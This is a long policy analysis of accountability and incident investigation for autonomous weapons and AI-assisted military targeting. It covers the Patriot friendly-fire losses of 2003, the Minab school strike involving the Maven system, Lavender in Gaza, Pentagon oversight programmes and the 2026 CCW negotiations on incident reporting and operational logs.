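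Responsibility may also be spread over many people, such as the team that labels the training images, the team that writes the steering code, and the commander who changes the settings before launch. Bo and colleagues point out that the law of war crimes covers only conduct connected with an armed conflict, which may exclude engineers who finished their work in peacetime. This would be less of an obstacle in Zaporizhzhia, since the developers very probably worked on the drone during the war. But under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would also have to show that an engineer helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime, which is much harder to prove than a coding error.

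Autonomy can make records better or worse. With machine learning, investigators may see the software's inputs and outputs without learning how it got from one to the other. But software can also record far more than a soldier remembers. Britain told the states discussing autonomous weapons in 2018 that automatic recording might improve accountability, and the United States made a similar argument in 2019. Both are right about what a log could contain, but an investigator still has to obtain it. Bo and colleagues conclude that a weapon that makes it impossible to trace conduct back to people would probably be incompatible with IHL, and that states should not deploy it.

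### The reply that commanders stay responsible

Supporters of the existing law respond to these difficulties by saying that commanders are responsible for what they launch. West argues that two established doctrines are enough, one holding commanders to account and the other holding states to account for their armed forces. In this view, the important task is to define what commanders need before they can fairly answer for an AI system, such as predictable equipment, proper training and discipline. Some government representatives told Bo and colleagues that autonomy could make responsibility easier to trace, because users program the conditions for an attack in advance and the weapon carries out their intent.

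Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that criminal law ties intent to a specific attack. A prosecutor is unlikely to charge a commander whose drone, flying unobserved, kills someone in a way the commander could not have foreseen.

He is probably right about such a case, but it covers fewer situations than it seems to. A commander who knows that a drone often mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks can foresee that kind of error, even if not the particular victim. A state may also be responsible for a violation even when no individual is guilty of a crime. The reply is therefore fairly convincing about who should answer for an autonomous attack, but it doesn't help an outsider prove what the commander knew, because the army that launched the attack holds the test reports.

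Bo and colleagues recommend more administrative investigations because a bad result may come from several small, noncriminal failures by different people. An inquiry that looks only for a guilty individual could miss all of these failures.

### Inquiries that need no suspected crime

A civilian-harm assessment can begin when an attack may have hurt civilians, even if nobody suspects a crime. In principle, it could therefore uncover a software error that broke no law.

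The US military made such assessments for years, with poor results. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 of them, covering the American air war in the Middle East since 2014, and found deeply flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. In one case, a military review found that an "object" on the video had been a child. None of the deadly failures the newspaper described, including that one, led to a finding of wrongdoing.

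In August 2021, an American missile killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives in Kabul. The following year, the Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon assigned about 200 people to it, including around 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Before an operation, they were to map where civilians lived and check the list of places that forces must not attack. Afterwards, a report of harm would lead to an assessment or investigation, and the lessons would go into training. Critics inside the military thought the law already protected civilians and that extra oversight would make commanders hesitate.

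The Trump administration cut most of the programme in 2025. ProPublica reports that the team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one, although the command refilled a few posts for the war with Iran. In May 2026 the Pentagon's Inspector General found that officials had begun shutting the programme down even though federal law required them to maintain it, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation. The Inspector General also found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the plan's 11 main objectives and had stopped funding a platform for tracking civilian harm, Al Jazeera's Arabic site (2026) reported.

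Senior commanders had opposed the cuts. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes a proposal to rebuild the staff from about two dozen to about 70, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not approved by the end of August. The Pentagon still reports some civilian deaths. It acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that leaves out strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (CBS News, 2026). But even an accurate count doesn't show whether anyone checked how the military chose its targets.

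Ceasefire's *UK military accountability*, which presents an analysis by Elizabeth Stubbins Bates and Mae Thompson, criticises Britain for weak initial investigations, poor record keeping and a lack of transparency over operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. Ceasefire wants the armed forces to track civilian casualties and investigate patterns of harm as well as single attacks. Poor records would do even more damage to an inquiry into a target that software had proposed, because an officer can try to remember why a house looked suspicious, but nobody can reconstruct an overwritten ranked list from memory.

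### Lavender and The Gospel in Gaza

Software that proposes targets should be easier to investigate than a drone's computer, because it runs on machines that survive the attack. But the public may still learn little, as with two Israeli systems used in Gaza.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army had reportedly checked a sample by hand and found that about one name in ten was wrong. The magazine reported that the Gospel proposed buildings as targets instead of people.

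The Israel Defense Forces denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. They said their database was not a list of people soldiers could attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. The six officers were anonymous, but their accounts are detailed and broadly agree. Both sides could be describing the same software while disagreeing about how officers used it. Time-stamped records of who opened each file, and for how long, would do much to settle the disagreement. No published Israeli inquiry is known to have tested either system against such records.

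An ordinary inquiry into one strike could also miss a high error rate in the target list. If a tenth of a 37,000-name list were wrong, about 3,700 people would be on it by mistake, though not all of them would have been attacked. An investigator looking into one of their deaths would find a single misidentification and perhaps a careless officer. The investigator would have to compare hundreds of cases to discover the error rate and judge whether officers should have trusted the list.

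### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images and other intelligence. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder.

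That morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Planners had apparently mistaken the school for a military site. A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have given it, so nothing in the known facts makes this an autonomous killing. The dispute is over how much Maven contributed to the planners' mistake.

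Most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's investigation comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises the Bloomberg report, says that walls separated the school from the base by 2017 and that a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military in 2026.

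The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. After the attack, the company added a feature that rechecks old intelligence for signs that a target is no longer valid. A person familiar with the matter said the feature had already found some anomalies.

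Reports on the Minab school strike emphasize different causes, but they are compatible. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the error to outdated data that people had maintained. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, the retired general David Petraeus says he believes that a human made the final decision. The wrong label was in the database before anyone used Maven, and a person probably approved the strike. But if staff trusted the software to catch mistakes it was not built to catch, the software contributed to the result even if it worked as Palantir intended. Lawfare also argues that AI allows bad data to cause harm much faster and on a much larger scale.

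By the officials' account, the investigators examined how people used the software. It is unclear whether they also reran Maven with the data it had on 28 February to see what it would have shown the planners. Such a test should be possible if the Pentagon kept the old data and software version. It could show whether a warning was available and, together with the users' activity records, whether anyone had time to notice it.

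The Pentagon has published nothing about this. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that lawmakers asked in March whether Maven had identified the school and whether a human had verified it. That month, Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, citing the pending investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, but its published conclusion doesn't establish what Maven showed the planners.

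Officials described the report as nearly complete for several months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In October the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline indefinitely by keeping the investigation open.

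## How armed forces investigate failures of their own automated weapons

When an army shoots down an allied aircraft by mistake, the duty to investigate violations of the law of war rarely applies, because that law mainly protects civilians and people in enemy hands. Armies usually investigate anyway, to prevent the weapon from being involved in another such accident.

A safety inquiry looks for causes. In the US military, its investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them, and they don't publish those statements. A legal or disciplinary inquiry collects evidence that commanders, courts and relatives can use, so its witnesses have reason to be careful about what they say. Suppose a drone hits a water tanker because an engineer skipped a test. The engineer might admit this to a safety board but, on a lawyer's advice, say nothing to a disciplinary one.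 The safety board would then understand the failure better, but outsiders would probably see less of what it learned.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its software classifies each object the radar tracks, and depending on the settings, either the crew or the software launches a missile.

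Late on 22 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. One had just begun to descend when an air defence battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, the Tornado's crew, died instantly.

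An RAF Board of Inquiry and US Army investigators worked on the case in parallel. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they shared information openly, and the British board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses of both countries. The board found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base met these criteria. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

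Two ways of recognising the Tornado also failed. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers coded radio queries. The battery queried the Tornado in an encrypted mode and got no answer, most likely because the transponder had lost power. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

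The codes may have been missing because the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board listed this "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but the word meant that the crew were working alone, not that the software fired by itself. FlightGlobal confusingly wrote that the missing equipment had restricted the battery to "autonomous mode". The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the second Tornado had a working transponder. A crew who knew the two aircraft were flying together would have been more likely to override the software.

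Training made Patriot crews less likely to override the system. They learned to react quickly, engage early and trust it, and their instructors had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. People approved the launch, so this was not an autonomous killing, but they had little reason to doubt the software's classification.

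The inquiry took 12 months, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament in May 2004 that no single cause was to blame and placed the summary in its library. The RAF accepted the board's 12 recommendations and added others, including an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the RAF had also taken steps to fit a new IFF system to all its Tornados.

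### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, FlightGlobal reports, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado loss, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 over Iraq. US Central Command investigated his death and concluded that the Patriot system had misidentified his jet as an Iraqi ballistic missile.

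Accounts differ on how the launch happened. The AI Incident Database, on a page that reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the case as a misclassification that killed the pilot "Upon Approval to Fire". Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a false missile track appeared on the screens, and the officer in charge told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the battery was set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

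If Scharre is right, software launched the missile that killed White, 17 years before the fighting in Libya. It is less clear that software chose the target, because the officers were already watching that track, though none had decided to attack it. White's death is still an earlier and better documented candidate for the first autonomous killing than any of the usual three.

The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and published a short summary in January 2005. They found that IFF had performed poorly and that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. They also thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the war and wanted crews to have more control.

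Figures in their summary help explain the accidents. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a ballistic missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be friendly aircraft. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every alarm for one would be false, however accurate the software was. A crew in one control station could hardly have noticed this, but someone with the records of every battery could have.

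John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the response to the accidents, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had been slow to give crews the training they needed to supervise such an automated weapon.

### An airliner in 1988 and a South African gun

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and records its own data. During a gun battle with small Iranian boats, the crew came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators found from the tapes that Aegis had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had misread the displays or misheard each other under stress. Without the tapes, the Navy might have believed the crew or blamed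 the software. The captain approved the launch, so this wasn't an autonomous killing.

The Pentagon published a censored version of Fogarty's report that August. It did not reveal that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired. Admiral William Crowe, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged this in 1992. The published report was therefore a much better guide to what had happened at the consoles than to what the ship was doing in those waters.

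In October 2007, a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun swung round while firing during an exercise at Lohatlha, South Africa, and killed nine soldiers. Reporters initially suspected the software, and people still tell it as a story about a robot cannon. A military board of inquiry was able to examine the gun, and in January 2008 the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, announced that the cause was mechanical, a small pin that had sheared.

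### Who died and who held the records

In all four cases the dead were allies, comrades or plainly civilians, so somebody with influence wanted an explanation. The investigators also had the weapon or its records. In Libya and near Bakhmut, the reported victims were enemy soldiers, and outsiders had neither the drones nor their records.

Some inquiries go ahead without a death or without the cooperation of the weapon's owner. *Service inquiry (SI)*, a Ministry of Defence page, lists an inquiry into the crash of an uncrewed British Watchkeeper aircraft at West Wales Airport in October 2014. Nobody died, and the inquiry was apparently held because an expensive aircraft had been lost in peacetime. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian specialists recovered a Russian drone's files without any help from the army that had launched it. In both cases, however, the investigators had the evidence.

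The school strike in Minab fits this explanation less well. Most of the dead were children and the Pentagon holds the targeting records, yet nine months later it has published no findings. The delay alone proves little, since the RAF took nearly 14 months to publish its summary on the Tornado. Britain took even longer to publish its report on the friendly fire that hit a Royal Marine landing craft in March 2003. Investigators had finished by that December, but the Public Accounts Committee found that the report came out 26 months later. Sympathetic victims and good records make an inquiry likely, but they don't guarantee that its results will be published soon.

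It probably also helps if a second government has access to the evidence. The RAF held the Tornado's recorder and the US Army held the Patriot's data, so each could check the other's account. The British board also asked its liaison officers at US Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did. Iran can examine the ruins in Minab, but it has no access to the American database that listed the school as a military site.

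### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue update

Scharre led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons that the Pentagon issued in 2012. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, quotes the directive's aim, which is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive defines failure broadly enough that both Patriot accidents would qualify. Its definition includes coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, enemy deception and situations that nobody foresaw.

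Most of the directive's requirements apply before a weapon is fielded. Gallego (2026), a US senator, says the 2023 version includes procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow people to stop them and resist manipulation by an enemy. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from this review. These systems are much like the Patriot, so the review may not cover the kind of automated weapon whose failures are best documented, though the testing requirements still apply.

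Stumborg and colleagues found that by December 2021 nobody had put forward a weapon that needed the senior review. It is hard to know how the Pentagon has applied the directive since then. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from degraded performance or lost data. The term appears nowhere else in the public text, although a classified annex may use it. The definition also fits the accidents of 2003 poorly, because the software that mistook the Tornado for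 a missile had not degraded and was applying its criteria exactly as programmed.

A week after the order, Senator Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons or by people acting on an AI system's recommendations. He also asked whether an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published an update to the 2023 directive.

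### The Pentagon's incident repository

The Pentagon has been planning to collect reports of AI failures since at least 2022. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) reported that each part of the department was to tell the chief digital and AI officer about failure modes within a year. In November 2023 the department listed an "AI Incident Repository" among about 70 tools for responsible AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023) reported that department staff couldn't use the repository yet because it was still in development. In the meantime, the list linked to the public AI Incident Database.

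There is no public sign that the repository ever opened. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in October 2026 that the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

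The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some for recognising targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly excuse this, but somebody has to notice a failure before it can be recorded in a repository.

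Congress may make the repository compulsory. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's defence bill that would set one up for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also require autonomous weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. Such records could have settled much of the argument about Zaporizhzhia if the drone had been American and investigators had recovered them. MeriTalk reports that the House version would create an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme across the department. Neither scheme was law in late November, when Congress was still negotiating the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

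The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The act does not require these reports to cover what goes wrong afterwards, and they go to committees, not the public.

### Learning from a failure in the field

*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes what armies should do with such reports. Armies already review weapons before buying them and take precautions before each attack. Kwik focuses on failures that nobody could have predicted, which armies tend to write off as accidents. Even if the first such failure was unavoidable, later repeats of it may have been preventable.

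In the paper's hypothetical example, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the pattern on their traditional clothing, seen from a certain angle, confuses the software. The army had tested the drones with local clothing, but not from that angle. Several platoons report similar incidents.

Under Kwik's proposal, each platoon would report what happened, and analysts would look for a common cause. Commanders would then adapt, perhaps by warning other units or keeping the drones away from villages. The lawyers and engineers who had approved the weapon would review it again using what the army had learned. The cycle would repeat for as long as the weapon was in use.

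Pooling the reports matters because a single unit may see too few mistakes to recognize a common cause. Suppose the software makes this mistake once in 200 attacks, and each of 20 platoons carries out 200 attacks a month. A typical platoon would see one mistaken killing that month and could reasonably attribute it to chance. An analyst with all the reports would see about 20, and might notice that the victims had worn the same pattern.

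Kwik doesn't present this as a binding duty, but argues that the spirit of IHL requires feasible steps to stop a failure from recurring once the risk is knowable. Kwik also assumes that armies act in good faith. In practice, an army may not find out that a failure has occurred. In the paper's second example, a chatbot that helps officers analyse targets starts to prioritise speed over accuracy because they write to it urgently. The army learns about the error only from a scathing report by a non-governmental organisation. A crew whose drone has flown beyond radio range may never learn of the drone's mistake, and so can't report it.

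### The case for administrative accountability

Dickinson (2018) argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that lawyers have focused too much on criminal trials and too little on "administrative accountability", meaning the inquiries, sanctions and reforms that an army or government department can impose itself. Most crimes require intent, which is hard to prove when software selects the target, but an administrative inquiry can go ahead without proof of intent.

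The Tornado inquiry supports this argument. The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, so a criminal case would probably have failed, and an acquittal would not have fixed the classification criteria or the missing IFF codes. The board could consider the crew's actions, the criteria and the codes together. Dickinson also expects such procedures to create a group of experts inside government who care about the rules and encourage others to do the same. Such a group can form, but it may not last. The Pentagon built up a staff to reduce civilian harm after 2022 and cut most of it in 2025.

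One objection is the cost of recording and storing data from every weapon and paying people to analyse it. Stumborg and colleagues propose making audit logs a measurable requirement in contracts, which would at least settle the matter before a weapon is built. But the logs would be of little use without analysts. In 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He expected the cut to save $300 million a year. Staffing has since partly recovered, and the Senate bill would give the office more work on autonomous weapons.

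Armed forces can have good reason to keep details of an investigation secret. A full account of the Tornado accident would have shown Iraq which flight paths the Patriot treated as hostile. But secrecy can also hide the rules outsiders need to judge an attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in April 2026 the US military approved new targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The latest public edition dates from 2018. The Pentagon says a human is always involved in critical decisions, but outsiders can't check that against an unpublished procedure.

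Commanders' incentives may be the most serious problem, because commanders decide which failures get reported. An officer who reports that a drone nearly hit a friendly patrol may lose the drone for a month, and perhaps a promotion. Current policy adds to the pressure. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth told commanders in September 2026 to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using new counter-drone weapons, and anyone who rejects a request to use one must sign an explanation. There is good reason for this, because enemy drones kill soldiers while officials deliberate. But counter-drone weapons, like the Patriot, have to tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones in seconds.

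Confidential safety reporting makes witnesses less afraid to speak, which is why military aviation uses it. It works best for near misses, when no one has died and no relatives are asking questions. After a death, the confidentiality that protects witnesses also keeps their statements from the victims' families, so an army that wants the families' trust has to run a second inquiry whose findings it can publish.

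## What states have agreed about reporting incidents

No treaty obliges a state to tell anyone else when one of its autonomous weapons kills the wrong person. The closest states have come is one sentence in a negotiating draft. The words about investigating and reporting had been removed from it before states last debated it in public, in September 2026.

*Rolling text* (2025), from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), collects the wording on which the group had provisionally agreed by 18 December 2025. Under its final paragraph, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents with these weapons "that may involve violations of IHL" (international humanitarian law). All of this wording was tentative, because the group had agreed to treat nothing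 as settled until everything was.

### What the December draft would have required

Suppose again that an autonomous drone hits a village water tanker and kills the driver. The crew tell their battalion, a military lawyer opens a file, and the defence ministry receives a report and orders more training. The army has done everything in the December paragraph, and it can keep all of it secret. "Internal" means that the report goes up the army's own chain of command, so the army would not have to inform the driver's family, the country where he died or the United Nations.

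The paragraph also did not set a deadline or standard of proof, or require the investigators to be independent of the unit that launched the drone. The Geneva Academy's 2019 guidelines recommend prompt and independent investigations, but they are not binding.

The phrase "may involve violations of IHL" narrows the duty further. It leaves out near misses, most friendly fire and the deaths of enemy soldiers, even if nobody can explain why the software chose them. The draft does not cover systems that only propose targets. Most of the best-known cases would therefore not have triggered the duty.

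| Event | Would the December paragraph have applied? |
|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Probably not. The UN panel described attacks on supply convoys and retreating soldiers, who are generally lawful targets |
| Test near Bakhmut | Only if the launch was indiscriminate, for instance because the software would have attacked anyone in the area |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | Probably not. A Patriot battery can fire automatically, but shooting down an ally by mistake does not normally violate IHL |
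| School in Minab, 2026 | No. People had set the missiles' target, so these were not autonomous weapons. The older duty to investigate possible war crimes still applies |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Yes, for Russia, if the drone could select its own targets |

In Zaporizhzhia, Russia would have investigated its own attack and reported the result only internally. Such an investigation could still be useful because it creates records. The New York Times could expose the flaws in American air strikes only because the US military had written its own assessments of civilian harm.

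### Ukraine, Peru and Mozambique on the word "internal"

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new version of the text in June 2026, a draft report in July and further suggestions in August. He told delegates at the opening meeting on 31 August that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the United Nations transcript. By then the sentence on incidents was paragraph 47.

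Delegates discussed it on 2 September. Ukraine wanted to keep it and argued that customary law already requires effective investigation, a duty that "does not lie exclusively within the internal jurisdiction of the state", according to the United Nations transcript. Ukraine had good reason to care. In the Zaporizhzhia case, the dead and the wreckage were in Ukraine, while the crew and presumably the mission file were on the Russian side, so a mechanism internal to Russia would give Ukrainian prosecutors nothing. But Ukraine is also testing weapons that select their own targets, and a stronger duty would have applied to its own forces too.

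Peru said it could accept "effective mechanisms" without the word "internal". Dropping that word would have made clear that a state could meet its duty through a joint inquiry or by handing a case to someone else, but it would not have forced any army to let outsiders investigate.

Mozambique preferred to keep the word "internal" and let each state decide how to implement the duty. Many governments would find this easier to accept because their armies already have military police, inspectors and lawyers with their own procedures. A government could also call an existing complaints office an effective mechanism, and no one would be entitled to disagree.

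### The proposal to keep operational logs

The most useful suggestion for investigators came from an observer, Utrecht University, which was also speaking for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security. It proposed adding a sentence to paragraph 47 saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them "recount and review" how the weapons had functioned.

The proposal came from a dispute over another paragraph, in which the chair had listed qualities that autonomous weapons should have, such as being predictable and traceable. Britain explained that engineers call a system traceable if they can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind its output. Several governments doubted that such terms had a settled legal meaning. Utrecht proposed writing the substance of the terms into the paragraphs where it would be needed, and traceability is needed most when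 someone investigates an incident. The duty to keep records could then survive even if the list of qualities was dropped.

Governments were divided over the list. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 3 September, the United States said it would prefer to delete the list. Israel supported deletion and objected in particular to "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to international humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that it could not see how to ensure accountability without traceability. The chair postponed the matter.

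Utrecht's sentence was modest. It used "should", and the logs were for the state that owned the weapon, so an outside investigator would have gained no right to see them. It did not set a minimum period for keeping the logs or list what they should contain.

Taken literally, however, it could have changed how companies build drones. A small drone's log usually burns with it, so an army that wanted to "recount and review" an attack would need memory that survives the blast, or a drone that sends back a short record before it hits. Both add weight or cost, and a transmission can give away the drone's position. Armies would probably have argued that the mission file and the software version were enough, and even those would greatly help an investigator.

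States have already accepted record-keeping about another kind of weapon under the CCW, including some sharing with a former enemy. The treaty's amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, requires the parties to a conflict to record where they lay mines, keep the records and share them once the fighting stops. The comparison with drones is imperfect, because a drone's log may reveal how software still in service recognises its targets, while a minefield map reveals little after a war.

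Observers can suggest wording, which only states can adopt. None of the delegates who spoke on the incident paragraph the next afternoon took up the idea of logs.

### How the paragraph lost investigation and reporting

On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. He had shortened paragraph 47, which became paragraph 46 because he had removed an earlier paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the shortened paragraph contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

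That afternoon Britain pointed out that the words "investigation, reporting and appropriate action" had disappeared, so the sentence no longer made clear what the mechanisms were for. Britain suggested mechanisms "for addressing incidents", and South Korea agreed. That wording would have given the mechanisms a purpose but would not have restored the duty to investigate and report, since an army could address an incident by grounding a drone for a week without recording anything.

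Only five delegations spoke, and they spent the rest of their time on the verb. Russia wanted "States are encouraged to ensure" such mechanisms, because the paragraph concerned decisions at national level. The United States proposed "need to", explaining that it had been keeping "must" for existing legal obligations and did not think this was one. Britain and South Korea supported the American wording. Panama wanted "must", to guarantee accountability. The chair, In den Bosch, had been about to propose "need to" as a compromise, but he saw that Russia would not accept it and moved on to the next paragraph.

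The United States and Ukraine disagreed about the existing law, and each was partly right. The customary duty to investigate war crimes supports Ukraine's position, because a state can hardly meet that duty without somebody to receive reports and open cases. But the December wording also covered possible violations that fall short of war crimes, which states have much more freedom in handling, and no treaty requires a standing mechanism for one class of weapon. The text could have used "must" for suspected war crimes and a weaker verb for everything else, but none of the five delegations suggested this that afternoon.

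The neighbouring paragraph required states to prevent and suppress violations involving autonomous weapons "under their jurisdiction", and a dispute over its scope could matter more to armies that fight abroad. Turkey asked to limit the duty to a state's own territory, because lawyers disagree about how far jurisdiction extends. South Korea suggested tying it to a state's own use of the weapons. If a Turkish crew had unlawfully launched a Kargu-2 in Libya, South Korea's wording would have covered the attack, but Turkey's would not. Turkey's general duties under the law of war would have applied either way.

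### What the group adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. The final wording of the incident paragraph is unconfirmed. The published debates end before the adoption, so they don't show whether the paragraph was kept or which verb it used. The adopted text is in document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists among the session's papers.

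At least two of the report's substantive paragraphs were cut or merged between 3 and 4 September. On 3 September these paragraphs ran up to number 47, but the next day Turkey referred to the recommendations, which come after them, as paragraph 46. Russia had asked to delete paragraph 47, about taking the rules into account when designing weapons, but many other passages were also in dispute.

Austria later complained at a preparatory meeting in September that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria did not list the deletions there. The deletion it had publicly regretted the week before was of the paragraph on making and transferring weapons, so its complaint is not evidence that the incident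 paragraph was deleted. In den Bosch told the same meeting that the final report included measures on responsibility and accountability. The incident paragraph belonged to that part of the text, so it may well have survived in some form.

The duties to investigate and report are less likely to have been restored. The chair had removed them because he thought they intruded on internal matters, and every state present would have had to agree within about a day to put them back.

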